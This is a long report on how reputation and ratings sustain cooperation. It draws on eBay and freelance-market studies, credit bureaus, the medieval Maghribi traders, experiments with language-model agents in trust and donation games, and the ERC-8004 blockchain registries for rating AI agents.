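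In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate, both in games with a known end and in games without one. The answers were generally accurate, with some systematic errors, and participants expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game. Aoyagi and colleagues then inferred which strategies participants expected their partners to use. These beliefs correctly reflected the different classes of strategy that people used in each kind of game, but varied substantially between participants. Two people from the same population can therefore have quite different prior expectations of the same stranger.

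## Field evidence from marketplaces, lenders and merchants

In laboratory experiments, a computer recorded every decision correctly and often showed the record to the next partner. In real markets, traders supply most of the information themselves, and others have to decide whether to look it up. Sellers with good records also tend to have other advantages, such as better goods or longer experience, so their success doesn't prove that anyone read the ratings.

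### What a good record is worth on eBay

After a sale on eBay in the early 2000s, the buyer and seller could each leave the other a positive, neutral or negative rating and a one-line comment. Every listing showed the seller's net score, the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. Buyers usually paid before the seller shipped, so they had to rely on the seller's honesty.

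*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 15 earlier studies of seller ratings. Most found that sellers with better scores did better, but three found no benefit from positive ratings, and results for negative ratings were mixed. Experienced sellers also write better listings and answer questions faster, which researchers can't fully observe.

Resnick and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with one of their co-authors, an established postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities that started without ratings. He gave buyers the same service either way and put the two lots on sale in different weeks to make the pairing hard to notice.

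The analysis covered 198 pairs. The dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under his usual name and 56% of those listed under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established identity, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 18%.

The dealer's old customers are a bigger problem for interpreting the premium. People who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on his usual identity's lots, counting each bidder once per lot, but only 11% on the new identities' lots. Some or all of the premium may therefore come from customers' own experience of the dealer rather than his public score.

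### Negative ratings that buyers ignored

In a second test, the research team gave some of the new identities one or two negative ratings, complaining that an item was not as described. The dealer then listed 35 more pairs. Identities without a negative rating sold 16 lots and those with one or two sold 14. Buyers' willingness to pay did not differ measurably.

Neutral or negative ratings of new sellers helped predict further ones. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no others received a neutral or negative rating in 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating.

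Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which barely differed between the paired identities, and didn't click through to the details. They cite *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004), which found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's laboratory experiment, where donors saw the recipient's score before deciding, one more act of help made a clear difference.

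The buyers may also have had little reason to care about one negative rating, since it raised the risk of trouble by only 1.8 percentage points. Even if trouble always meant losing the whole payment, that would justify a discount of less than 2%, which a test with 35 pairs could hardly detect.

By the same reasoning, the 8.1% premium looks too large, since sellers with only a few ratings rarely caused recorded trouble. Sellers with no ratings may have been riskier. Buyers may also have been imposing something like Friedman and Resnick's dues, which deter cheats from starting again under a new name. But dues should fall as a newcomer builds up a record, and the new identities did no better after collecting 5 to 17 positive ratings each. Many bad sales may also never have appeared in the ratings.

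### Sellers after a first bad rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that when a seller received its first negative rating, its weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 122 four weeks later without the rating and 72 with it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

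Both results fit models in which buyers think a seller might never cheat. The first bad rating weakens that belief the most, so buyers learn less from later ones. The seller also has less of a reputation left to protect and may put in less effort. However, the ratings were not randomly assigned. A seller's earlier carelessness could by itself explain the bad rating, the falling sales and the further complaints.

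Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Sellers about to leave may have stopped protecting their reputations, like the chain store facing its last entrant, but bad ratings may also have driven sellers out. According to the 2004 version of the study, sellers who leave with bad records may re-enter under new identities.

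The fall in sales seems to conflict with Resnick and colleagues' finding that negative ratings had no effect, but their test was small and compared sellers with little reputation to lose.

### Missing complaints

Ratings can mislead even when all of them are sincere, because dissatisfied buyers often leave no feedback. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, studied this problem using eBay's internal data. The median seller had 100% positive ratings, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%, so the percentage hardly distinguished one seller from another.

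Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive no negative ratings, but 60 buyers praise one and only 40 praise the other. Both score 100% on eBay's measure, but they score 60% and 40% on Nosko and Tadelis's. In a large experiment, eBay gave sellers with high scores on the new measure more prominence in some users' search results, and those users were more likely to return and buy again. Missing ratings therefore contained information about seller quality, although sellers could probably have learned to manipulate the measure if it had been public.

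Some people don't report bad experiences because they fear retaliation. Klein and colleagues (2016) found that ratings on eBay became more informative after the site stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings in return. But Fradkin and colleagues (2019) found that the share of five-star ratings on Airbnb fell by only 1.2% when the site began to reveal both parties' reviews at the same time, which prevents either from retaliating in their review.

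### Rating inflation

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that ratings are also high because they have risen over time. They studied an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs that received a perfect five stars rose from 33% at the beginning of 2007 to 85% in 2016. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

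Filippas and colleagues tested whether freelancers' ratings rose because their work improved. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the program predicted only 4.25 stars for the later reviews. They attribute the 0.61-star difference, about two-thirds of the rise, to inflation. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The estimate assumes that words kept their meaning. If employers also became more generous with written praise, the true inflation was higher.

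For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a rating that it promised to keep private. About 15% privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave more than four stars.

The platform then began publishing averages of these private ratings, updating them only after every five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The ratings immediately started to rise, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. Since freelancers couldn't identify who had rated them badly, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers raised their ratings mainly because they didn't want to harm the freelancers' prospects. The platform made the change for everybody at once, so there was no control group.

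Their model shows how inflation affects a rating. Suppose half of all freelancers are skilled and do good work 80% of the time, while the rest do so 20% of the time. Satisfied employers always give a good rating, but only some dissatisfied ones give a bad rating.

| Dissatisfied employers who say so | Ratings that are good | Chance that a freelancer with a good rating is skilled | Chance that a freelancer with a bad rating is skilled |
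|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 90% | 53% | 20% |

Bad ratings become rare but remain as informative as before. A single good rating becomes almost uninformative, although a long run of them is still useful evidence. In the last row, a freelancer with ten good ratings and no bad ones is 79% likely to be skilled, so ten inflated ratings contain about as much information as one honest rating.

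Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, are more optimistic about long records. Using eBay data and a model in which buyers only sometimes leave a rating, they calculate that a reader who understands how ratings come about could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. A reader who takes five stars at face value will learn less, and newcomers don't yet have a record that long.

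The laboratory results gave little reason to expect this problem. In most helping games the record was the decision itself, so nobody had to choose between honesty and kindness when reporting it. Theorists have considered recipients who lie, usually for their own gain, but here people made the record less useful to the next employer out of kindness.

### What a first record is worth to a newcomer

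When an employer tries out an unknown worker, later employers can use what it learns without paying for it. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) argues that firms will therefore hire too few inexperienced workers unless the workers can compensate them for the trial. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels gave the same explanation for why their laboratory market worked less well with feedback than with fixed pairs.

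Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace for a short data-entry job. She gave some a brief public evaluation and others a detailed one covering matters such as speed and accuracy. Applicants who weren't selected served as a comparison group. Over the next two months, inexperienced workers who got the job earned nearly three times as much as those who didn't. The multiple is large partly because the inexperienced workers she didn't hire earned very little.

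A job might improve a worker's later employment because it teaches the worker something, or because being hired at all impresses other employers. But workers who received detailed evaluations had better later employment than workers who did the same job and received brief ones. At least part of the benefit therefore came from the information in the record.

The more serious threat is that the workers Pallais hired may have won later jobs that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. She looked at this too, and concluded that under plausible assumptions the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the cost of the experiment.

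Her newcomers gained much more from one evaluation than the postcard dealer's new identities gained from a dozen positive ratings. This makes sense if employers know little about an untested worker's ability, while a buyer can see photographs of the postcards and mainly needs to know that they will arrive. Nearly every eBay seller received positive ratings, so they may also have been too uninformative to change buyers' minds.

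### What credit bureaus add

Lenders have shared records for much longer than online shoppers have. A credit bureau collects lenders' reports on who has borrowed and whether they repaid, and passes them to other lenders when those borrowers apply for new loans. Some bureaus list only defaults, while others also show current debts and loans repaid on time.

A credit bureau can reduce defaults by helping lenders choose better borrowers, or by giving borrowers a stronger reason to repay. Suppose 80% of applicants default on 5% of their loans and the remaining 20%, who have defaulted before, default on 30%. A lender that can't distinguish them faces a default rate of 10%. If the bureau helps it turn away half of the riskier group, the rate falls to 7.8%, although no borrower behaves differently. If the remaining risky borrowers then learn that other lenders will see a default, and cut their rate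 to 20%, the overall rate falls to 6.7%.

A new credit bureau usually affects lenders' decisions and borrowers' behaviour at the same time, because it normally opens with publicity. *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2010) studies a case where the two effects came separately. A microfinance lender in Guatemala started using a credit bureau in one branch after another without telling its borrowers, so any early change in repayment had to come from the lender's decisions. About a year later, the researchers randomly chose groups of clients for a course on what the bureau was and how lenders used it, which let them measure the effect on borrowers' behaviour.

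The study found large efficiency gains for the lender from using the bureau, and further gains once borrowers understood how it worked. The second finding rests on random assignment, but the first is less secure because it depends on the order in which branches joined. If branches that were already improving joined earlier, their progress would be wrongly attributed to the bureau. The study also covers only one lender, and borrowers who already have a loan may react differently from people considering applying.

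The borrowers' response agrees with a laboratory experiment by Brown and Zehnder (2007), *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*. In that experiment, sharing records between lenders raised repayment substantially when borrowers mostly dealt with a new lender each time, but made little difference when they kept returning to the same one. In the Guatemalan study, a record that borrowers didn't know about could improve lenders' selection of borrowers but couldn't deter anyone from defaulting. Theoretical models usually assume that agents know who will read their records, so it is easy to overlook that deterrence depends on this knowledge.

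### Erased defaults in Chile

In 2012, a new law forced Chilean credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, or 21% of the adult population. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman (2018) used data on all bank borrowers in the country to find out who gained and who lost.

In the example above, deletion would make all applicants look alike, so a lender would expect each to have a 10% chance of defaulting. This helps people with an earlier default, whose predicted rate falls from 30%, and hurts everyone else, whose predicted rate doubles. Real lenders could still use other information, such as borrowing histories. Liberman and colleagues therefore trained machine-learning models to predict default with and without the deleted records, and used the difference between the predictions to measure how much each person's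 apparent risk had changed. They compared how borrowing changed after the deletion for people whose apparent risk had risen, fallen or hardly changed.

People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%, because the second group had borrowed much more to begin with. Poorer people with short borrowing histories lost the most if they had not defaulted and gained the most if they had. Because the policy moved credit between two groups of poor people, it was not a Pareto improvement. Liberman and colleagues estimate that it also lowered total gains from lending under various assumptions about how lenders set prices.

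The comparison's main weakness is that it assumes the groups' borrowing would have followed parallel paths without the law. That might be false if, for instance, economic conditions were affecting people with past defaults differently from others. The comparison also measures only the effect of a single, largely unexpected deletion. If borrowers came to expect regular amnesties, they might have less reason to repay, and lenders might respond by lending less to everyone.

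As the theory of cheap pseudonyms predicts, the losses fell on honest people with little history to show. The Chilean results are harder to compare with Pei's models, in which opportunists choose what to erase, because the Chilean law erased records for everyone who met its conditions, on a date every lender knew.

### The Maghribi traders

Online marketplaces and banks operate under modern law, so courts may account for some of the honesty their records appear to produce. Economists looking for examples of reputation working without courts have often turned to the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue.

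A merchant who shipped goods abroad needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could easily keep some of the money. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. They hired one another as agents, reported misconduct in their letters, and all refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he made amends. In one case from about 1055, traders heard that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled from one of them, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him.

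Greif's later model (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, explains why it could be in a Sicilian merchant's own interest to give up a useful agent who had cheated somebody else. Suppose an agent can steal 10 once, after which nobody will ever hire him again. He has a discount factor of 0.9, and one working relationship in ten ends each season for reasons unrelated to his conduct. When that happens, an agent in good standing finds a new employer at once, so a wage of 1 per season is enough to keep him honest. An agent already under boycott would find no other employer, so his job is worth less to him and keeping him honest takes a wage of 1.9 per season. As long as merchants expect the others to keep up the boycott, each of them saves money by joining it.

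Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argued that Greif's few cases do not show a coalition acting together. In their reading, individual merchants stopped dealing with agents who had let them down and complained about them to others, as merchants do in many places. They also argued that the merchants relied on courts and legally binding contracts to settle disputes.

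Greif replied the same year in *The Maghribi Traders*. He accused Edwards and Ogilvie of treating lawsuits about other matters as evidence about long-distance trade, and of misrepresenting the letters he had based his account on. He used both individual cases and counts from the surviving documents to argue that courts played only a marginal part in disputes between merchants and their agents.

Nobody can measure the effect of reputation here, because no comparable group of merchants traded without it. The letters are also a chance selection, and they are more likely to record suspicion than the reasons for honesty. A small number of boycotts doesn't show whether reputation kept merchants honest, since an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Courts may likewise keep people honest without many lawsuits.

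The laboratory evidence offers some support for Edwards and Ogilvie's scepticism about collective punishment. Camera and Casari's students responded mainly to how partners had treated them personally, much as Edwards and Ogilvie think the merchants did. But in Greif's model a merchant gains by boycotting someone who cheated another merchant, whereas the students gained nothing by boycotting someone who had cheated another student. The students also met for only an afternoon, while the merchants knew one another's families and exchanged letters for decades.

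Courts and reputation may have worked together. A court in Cairo could have given the Maghribis a shared verdict on who had cheated, even where it had no power to seize an agent's property in Sicily. Public institutions play the same role in the theory of judging rules.

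## Experiments with language-model agents

Song and colleagues' learners needed long training before they could use ratings. An agent built on a language model can read a plain-language record the first time it sees one, and its training text already contains many examples of trust and betrayal. Several teams have tested whether such agents use records sensibly without further training, with results ranging from a modest gain to almost full cooperation.

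### Reputation against other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues ran a broad comparison with six models: GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, all from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and labelled the actions neutrally instead of calling them "cooperate" and "defect".

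The models played four games in which rational, selfish players defect if they meet only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps 1 point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2, so a seller can gain by slightly undercutting its partner. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

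Under *repetition*, the same agents kept meeting and saw their last three rounds together. Under *reputation*, partners changed at random every round. In the simple version, an agent saw its partner's last three rounds. In the deeper version, it also saw earlier rounds played by its partner's previous partners, and by their previous partners. In both conditions, the prompts gave an 80% chance of another round.

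The other two mechanisms work within a single encounter. Under *mediation*, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. The plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Under *contracts*, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

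The next table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Game | No mechanism | Reputation, simple | Reputation, deeper | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
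| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Reputation helped, but much less than anything else did.

Contracts can spare an agent from having to predict what its partner will do. If a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes any defector pay its partner 2, for example, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Under reputation, an agent has to predict both how its partner will act and how later partners will react to what it does now. But contracts work only if someone can enforce the payments, and mediators work only if they carry out their announced plans.

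Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Average payoffs under repetition, mediation and contracts then rose to at least 0.99. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation because it requires a score for each combination of models, and in the reputation experiments all the models played in one changing population. It is therefore unknown whether payoffs under reputation would reach a similar level if users switched models in the same way.

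### Cooperation as one equilibrium among several

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the single encounter, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives players the payoffs of that outcome. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round.

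Their proof for reputation uses a version of the standing rule. To apply it, an agent needs the complete history of its partner, its partner's earlier partners, and so on.

The agents in the experiment saw only three rounds. For limited histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, that no player gains by departing from the cooperative strategy as long as the others follow it. But that strategy may rely on punishments that players wouldn't want to carry out if somebody defected. The same problem undermines image scoring.

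The temptation to defect was weak enough for such threats to work. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator. If its next three partners see this and defect in return, it loses 1 in each of those rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, almost twice the gain.

However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium agents will reach.

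### Games in which a good record is enough

The effect of reputation differed greatly between games, possibly because a better opinion of the partner doesn't always change the best action. It can in the trust game, where the investor gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back if the partner shares, but 0 by investing and 4 by holding back if the partner doesn't. The investor should therefore invest if it thinks the partner is more than 50% likely to share, even if it doesn't care about its own record. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate only if it cares about its own record.

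The stag hunt fits this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues included it as a check and left it out of their averages. The models averaged 3.67 points with no mechanism and 4.96 with simple records, where 5 is full cooperation. Simple records also did better than repetition (4.79), mediation (4.71) or contracts (4.33). Reputation's low ranking in the main results therefore applies to games where players can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. The games also differ in how many players and actions they have, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

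### How the models reacted to records

When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. More surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This differs from the worked example at the start of the report, where each recorded act of cooperation made the partner look more trustworthy.

The models may have been reacting to a group that was turning hostile, rather than distrusting good records as such. All the agents started together, so partners without a history appeared only in the first round, before anyone had seen a defection. In later rounds, a partner that cooperated in the last round might also have defected in the two before it. Testing newcomers who joined an established group would separate these possibilities, but the experiment didn't include any.

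In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time. The Gemini models were more trusting but did not benefit from it. With simple records, they averaged 1.01 points in the public goods game, about what they would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.22.

A few defectors can also do more damage when partners change. Two cooperative models that play each other repeatedly can do well whatever happens in other pairs. If they change partners in a mixed population, both will meet defectors, and later partners must work out that any punishment of those defectors was justified. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this as one reason why reputation did worse than repetition.

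GPT-5.2 also sorted the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. Under every mechanism, the models mostly wrote about maximising their own payoff and about equilibrium play. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions, an unusually high rate. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation. The models' reasoning apparently recognised that cooperation could be profitable, but did not describe it as a way to reward a stranger for treating others well. This evidence is only suggestive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice, and GPT-5.2 was itself one of the models tested.

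### More information, less cooperation

Deeper histories led to lower payoffs than simple ones in all four games, although nearly two thirds of the difference in average payoff came from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that language models handle long histories poorly, and note that people often prefer simple information too. Their tests of record length only weakly support this suspicion. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, agents cooperated 49% of the time when they saw two past rounds, 41% with three and 42% with four.

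A higher chance of another round also seemed to reduce cooperation, although in theory it should make a good record more valuable. With simple records, cooperation was 54% at a 70% chance of another round and 32% at a 90% chance.

The scoring method may account for some of this difference. To reduce the role of luck, Tewolde and colleagues ran every game for 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. The first round then counts for about 30% of the score when the chance of another round is 70%, but only 13% when it is 90%. If cooperation starts high and then declines, its measured average will be lower at 90% even if the models behave identically in both cases.

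### Gossip among copies of one model

An earlier study, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), used a donor game to examine reputation among language models. According to Tewolde and colleagues, each model played only with copies of itself. Agents saw what their partner had done in the last round and similar information about earlier partners. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* points out that the game had a known end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Cooperation in such a game may reflect a model's general willingness to help, and is poor evidence that the model responds to reputational incentives.

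*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested eight models in its donation game with gossip, again with one model per population. The game had no known end, and no two agents met twice. Recipients chose one of five tones for their messages about donors, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors could read all earlier messages. In the control condition, nobody posted messages. The table below shows how often donors helped.

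| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of their developers have since released stronger ones. The study classifies the last four as reasoning models and the others as chat models. The three lowest figures with gossip are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points over five runs.

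The reasoning models followed the theory closely. They never helped without gossip, and even with gossip they mostly defected when the game had a known last round. They cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more. Some chat models kept helping in the game with a known last round, where helping could not increase their payoff.

Each agent made only four decisions as a donor in the "infinite" game, so the results show how these models behave early in the game. Cooperation could still decline later, as it did in Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis's experiment with people.

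The study also tested how well gossip withstands abuse. When one agent always defected and never posted, the others gradually stopped helping it. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, partly because they checked the messages against their own experience.

Replacing the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, sharply reduced cooperation if nobody told the agents which digit was good. Even when the meaning was fixed in advance, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. Song and colleagues' learners had a similar problem, developing a rating that an outsider would have taken to mean the opposite. Agents that share a language can avoid this problem because they already agree on what praise means.

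### Agents that choose their partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents avoid partners they distrust. (This is a different team from the one that trained 400 learners on a grid.) In their system, RepuNet, each agent writes an evaluation of everyone it meets, with a score from −1 to 1, and revises it after further encounters or gossip. Agents then decide whom to stay connected to.

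Twenty GPT-4o mini agents took part in three scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The prompts made some agents favour the group's welfare and others their own. The table below shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version of the system | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
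| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added two to four percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It mattered less here than in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* because agents could meet the same partner again and remember how it had behaved.

When agents had reputations, cooperative ones formed dense clusters and cut off those with poor evaluations. In Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 and cooperating with a defector loses only 1, so according to Clark and colleagues' theory, first-order records can support cooperation only if players can walk away. However, none of the experiment's four versions combined reputations with randomly assigned partners, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing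 partners.

In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of gossip was positive, and agents with better reputations were mentioned more often. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. Employers in the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied were similarly reluctant to criticise, which made their good ratings less informative. A population that relied only on such gossip might likewise learn little about its worst members.

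### Explaining the disagreement

All three recent studies found that reputation increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma or donation game, but by very different amounts. (In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs on the 0-to-1 scale are also cooperation rates.)

| | Tewolde and colleagues | *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in one population | Six, mixed | One | One |
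| Agents' goals | Their own points | Their own long-run payoff | Mixed, some prosocial |
| Partners | Random | Random, never the same twice | Random or chosen by reputation |
| What agents read | Lists of actions and points | Recipients' messages | Their own evaluations, and gossip |
| Cooperation without reputation | 10% | 0% to 36% | 9% |
| Cooperation with reputation | 36% to 41% | 60% to 100% | 93% |

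Prosocial agents may have helped RepuNet by giving other agents partners to cooperate with from the start. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners benefited from fixed cooperators in the same way. But cooperation still fell to 9% without reputation, so the prosocial agents couldn't sustain it alone. The choice of model may also have mattered. GPT-4o mini was the most cooperative model without gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, so it may be unusually easy to get it to cooperate.

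*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* found high cooperation rates without prosocial agents or partner choice. But its agents had the advantage of playing with copies of themselves. When one agent concludes that cooperation is worthwhile, its partners will often reason the same way, which makes the cooperative equilibrium easier to reach. Tewolde and colleagues' agents also played with models that drew different conclusions from the same record, as agents from different developers would.

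The wording of the prompts may matter just as much. Both studies told agents that later partners might respond to what they did now, so this reminder can't explain the difference. But *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also called the actions "cooperate" and "defect", told agents to judge whether a partner was trustworthy, and offered them tones such as praise and criticism. These words suggest a norm, even though the agents' stated goal was selfish. Tewolde and colleagues' agents saw a list of moves such as "A0", with the points each player received, and had to work out for themselves what counted as good behaviour. Testing the same mixed population with both kinds of record would show how much the wording contributes.

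### What a stranger's model reveals

An agent that meets a stranger with no record may still know which language model the stranger runs on, and could base its initial expectations on that model's past behaviour. This would have been useful in the single encounters that Tewolde and colleagues studied, where GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and the other models hardly ever did.

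The same model can behave very differently in another setting. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning went from never helping without gossip to always helping with it. Earlier studies of fixed pairs also seem to conflict. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues (2025) found that older models were more forgiving than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ren and colleagues cite Akata and colleagues (2025) for the finding that models often defected permanently after a single betrayal. An expectation based on a model's name is therefore most useful when it comes from the same kind of game, with similar instructions and information about partners.

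## Reputation registries for deployed AI agents

In the experiments above, every agent kept one identity, and researchers ran the system that stored the records. Agents that meet on the open internet have no such system. ERC-8004 is one attempt to provide it. It is a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs and add entries to a public ledger. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the system went live on 29 January 2026.

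### From a rating to a decision

The standard defines three registries, each a program on the blockchain. The Identity Registry gives an agent a number and a link to a file in which its owner describes the agent and lists ways to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and has a deposit at stake.

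Suppose that a client, C, has paid agent B to summarise a contract and wants to rate the result. C sends B's number and a value such as 80 to the Reputation Registry. C can also include two tags that name what the value measures and a link to a file with more detail. The registry checks that C is neither B's owner nor someone the owner has authorised to run B, but it doesn't check whether C ever dealt with B. C can later revoke the rating but can't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply.

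When agent A considers hiring agent B, it gives the registry a list of reviewers whose ratings it wants to count. The registry returns the number of ratings and their average. If A has never heard of any of the reviewers, it can use a service that scores agents. Quicknode's service combines sub-scores for feedback, validation, reliability and resistance to Sybil identities. Quicknode notes that another service could compute a different score from the same entries.

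The specification leaves it to independent services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and it lets reviewers invent their own tags and scales. According to a draft on Ethereum's standards site, the registries can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

In the early drafts, clients could leave feedback only if the rated agent had authorised them, which might have let agents avoid clients likely to complain. The deployed version lets almost anyone rate an agent. For example, Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an entry from the day after the launch, gives agent 14645 a value of 80. The comment is a prediction that standardised agent interactions will change the industry, with no mention of a task or payment. An unfiltered average gives this entry as much weight as C's rating of actual work.

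### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. They found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three. The paper's figures have changed between versions since it first appeared in June 2026, and the table gives the latest ones.

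| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
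| Rated agents with no valid rating once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered identities are placeholders or copies of a template. Even the second row may overstate the number of working agents, since it counts services that owners declare.

The average rating often has no clear meaning. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" seem to have rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100. If one reviewer gives 5 out of 5 and another gives 86 out of 100, the registry's average is 45.5. On Base, more than 700 entries record an agent's revenue instead of an opinion of its work.

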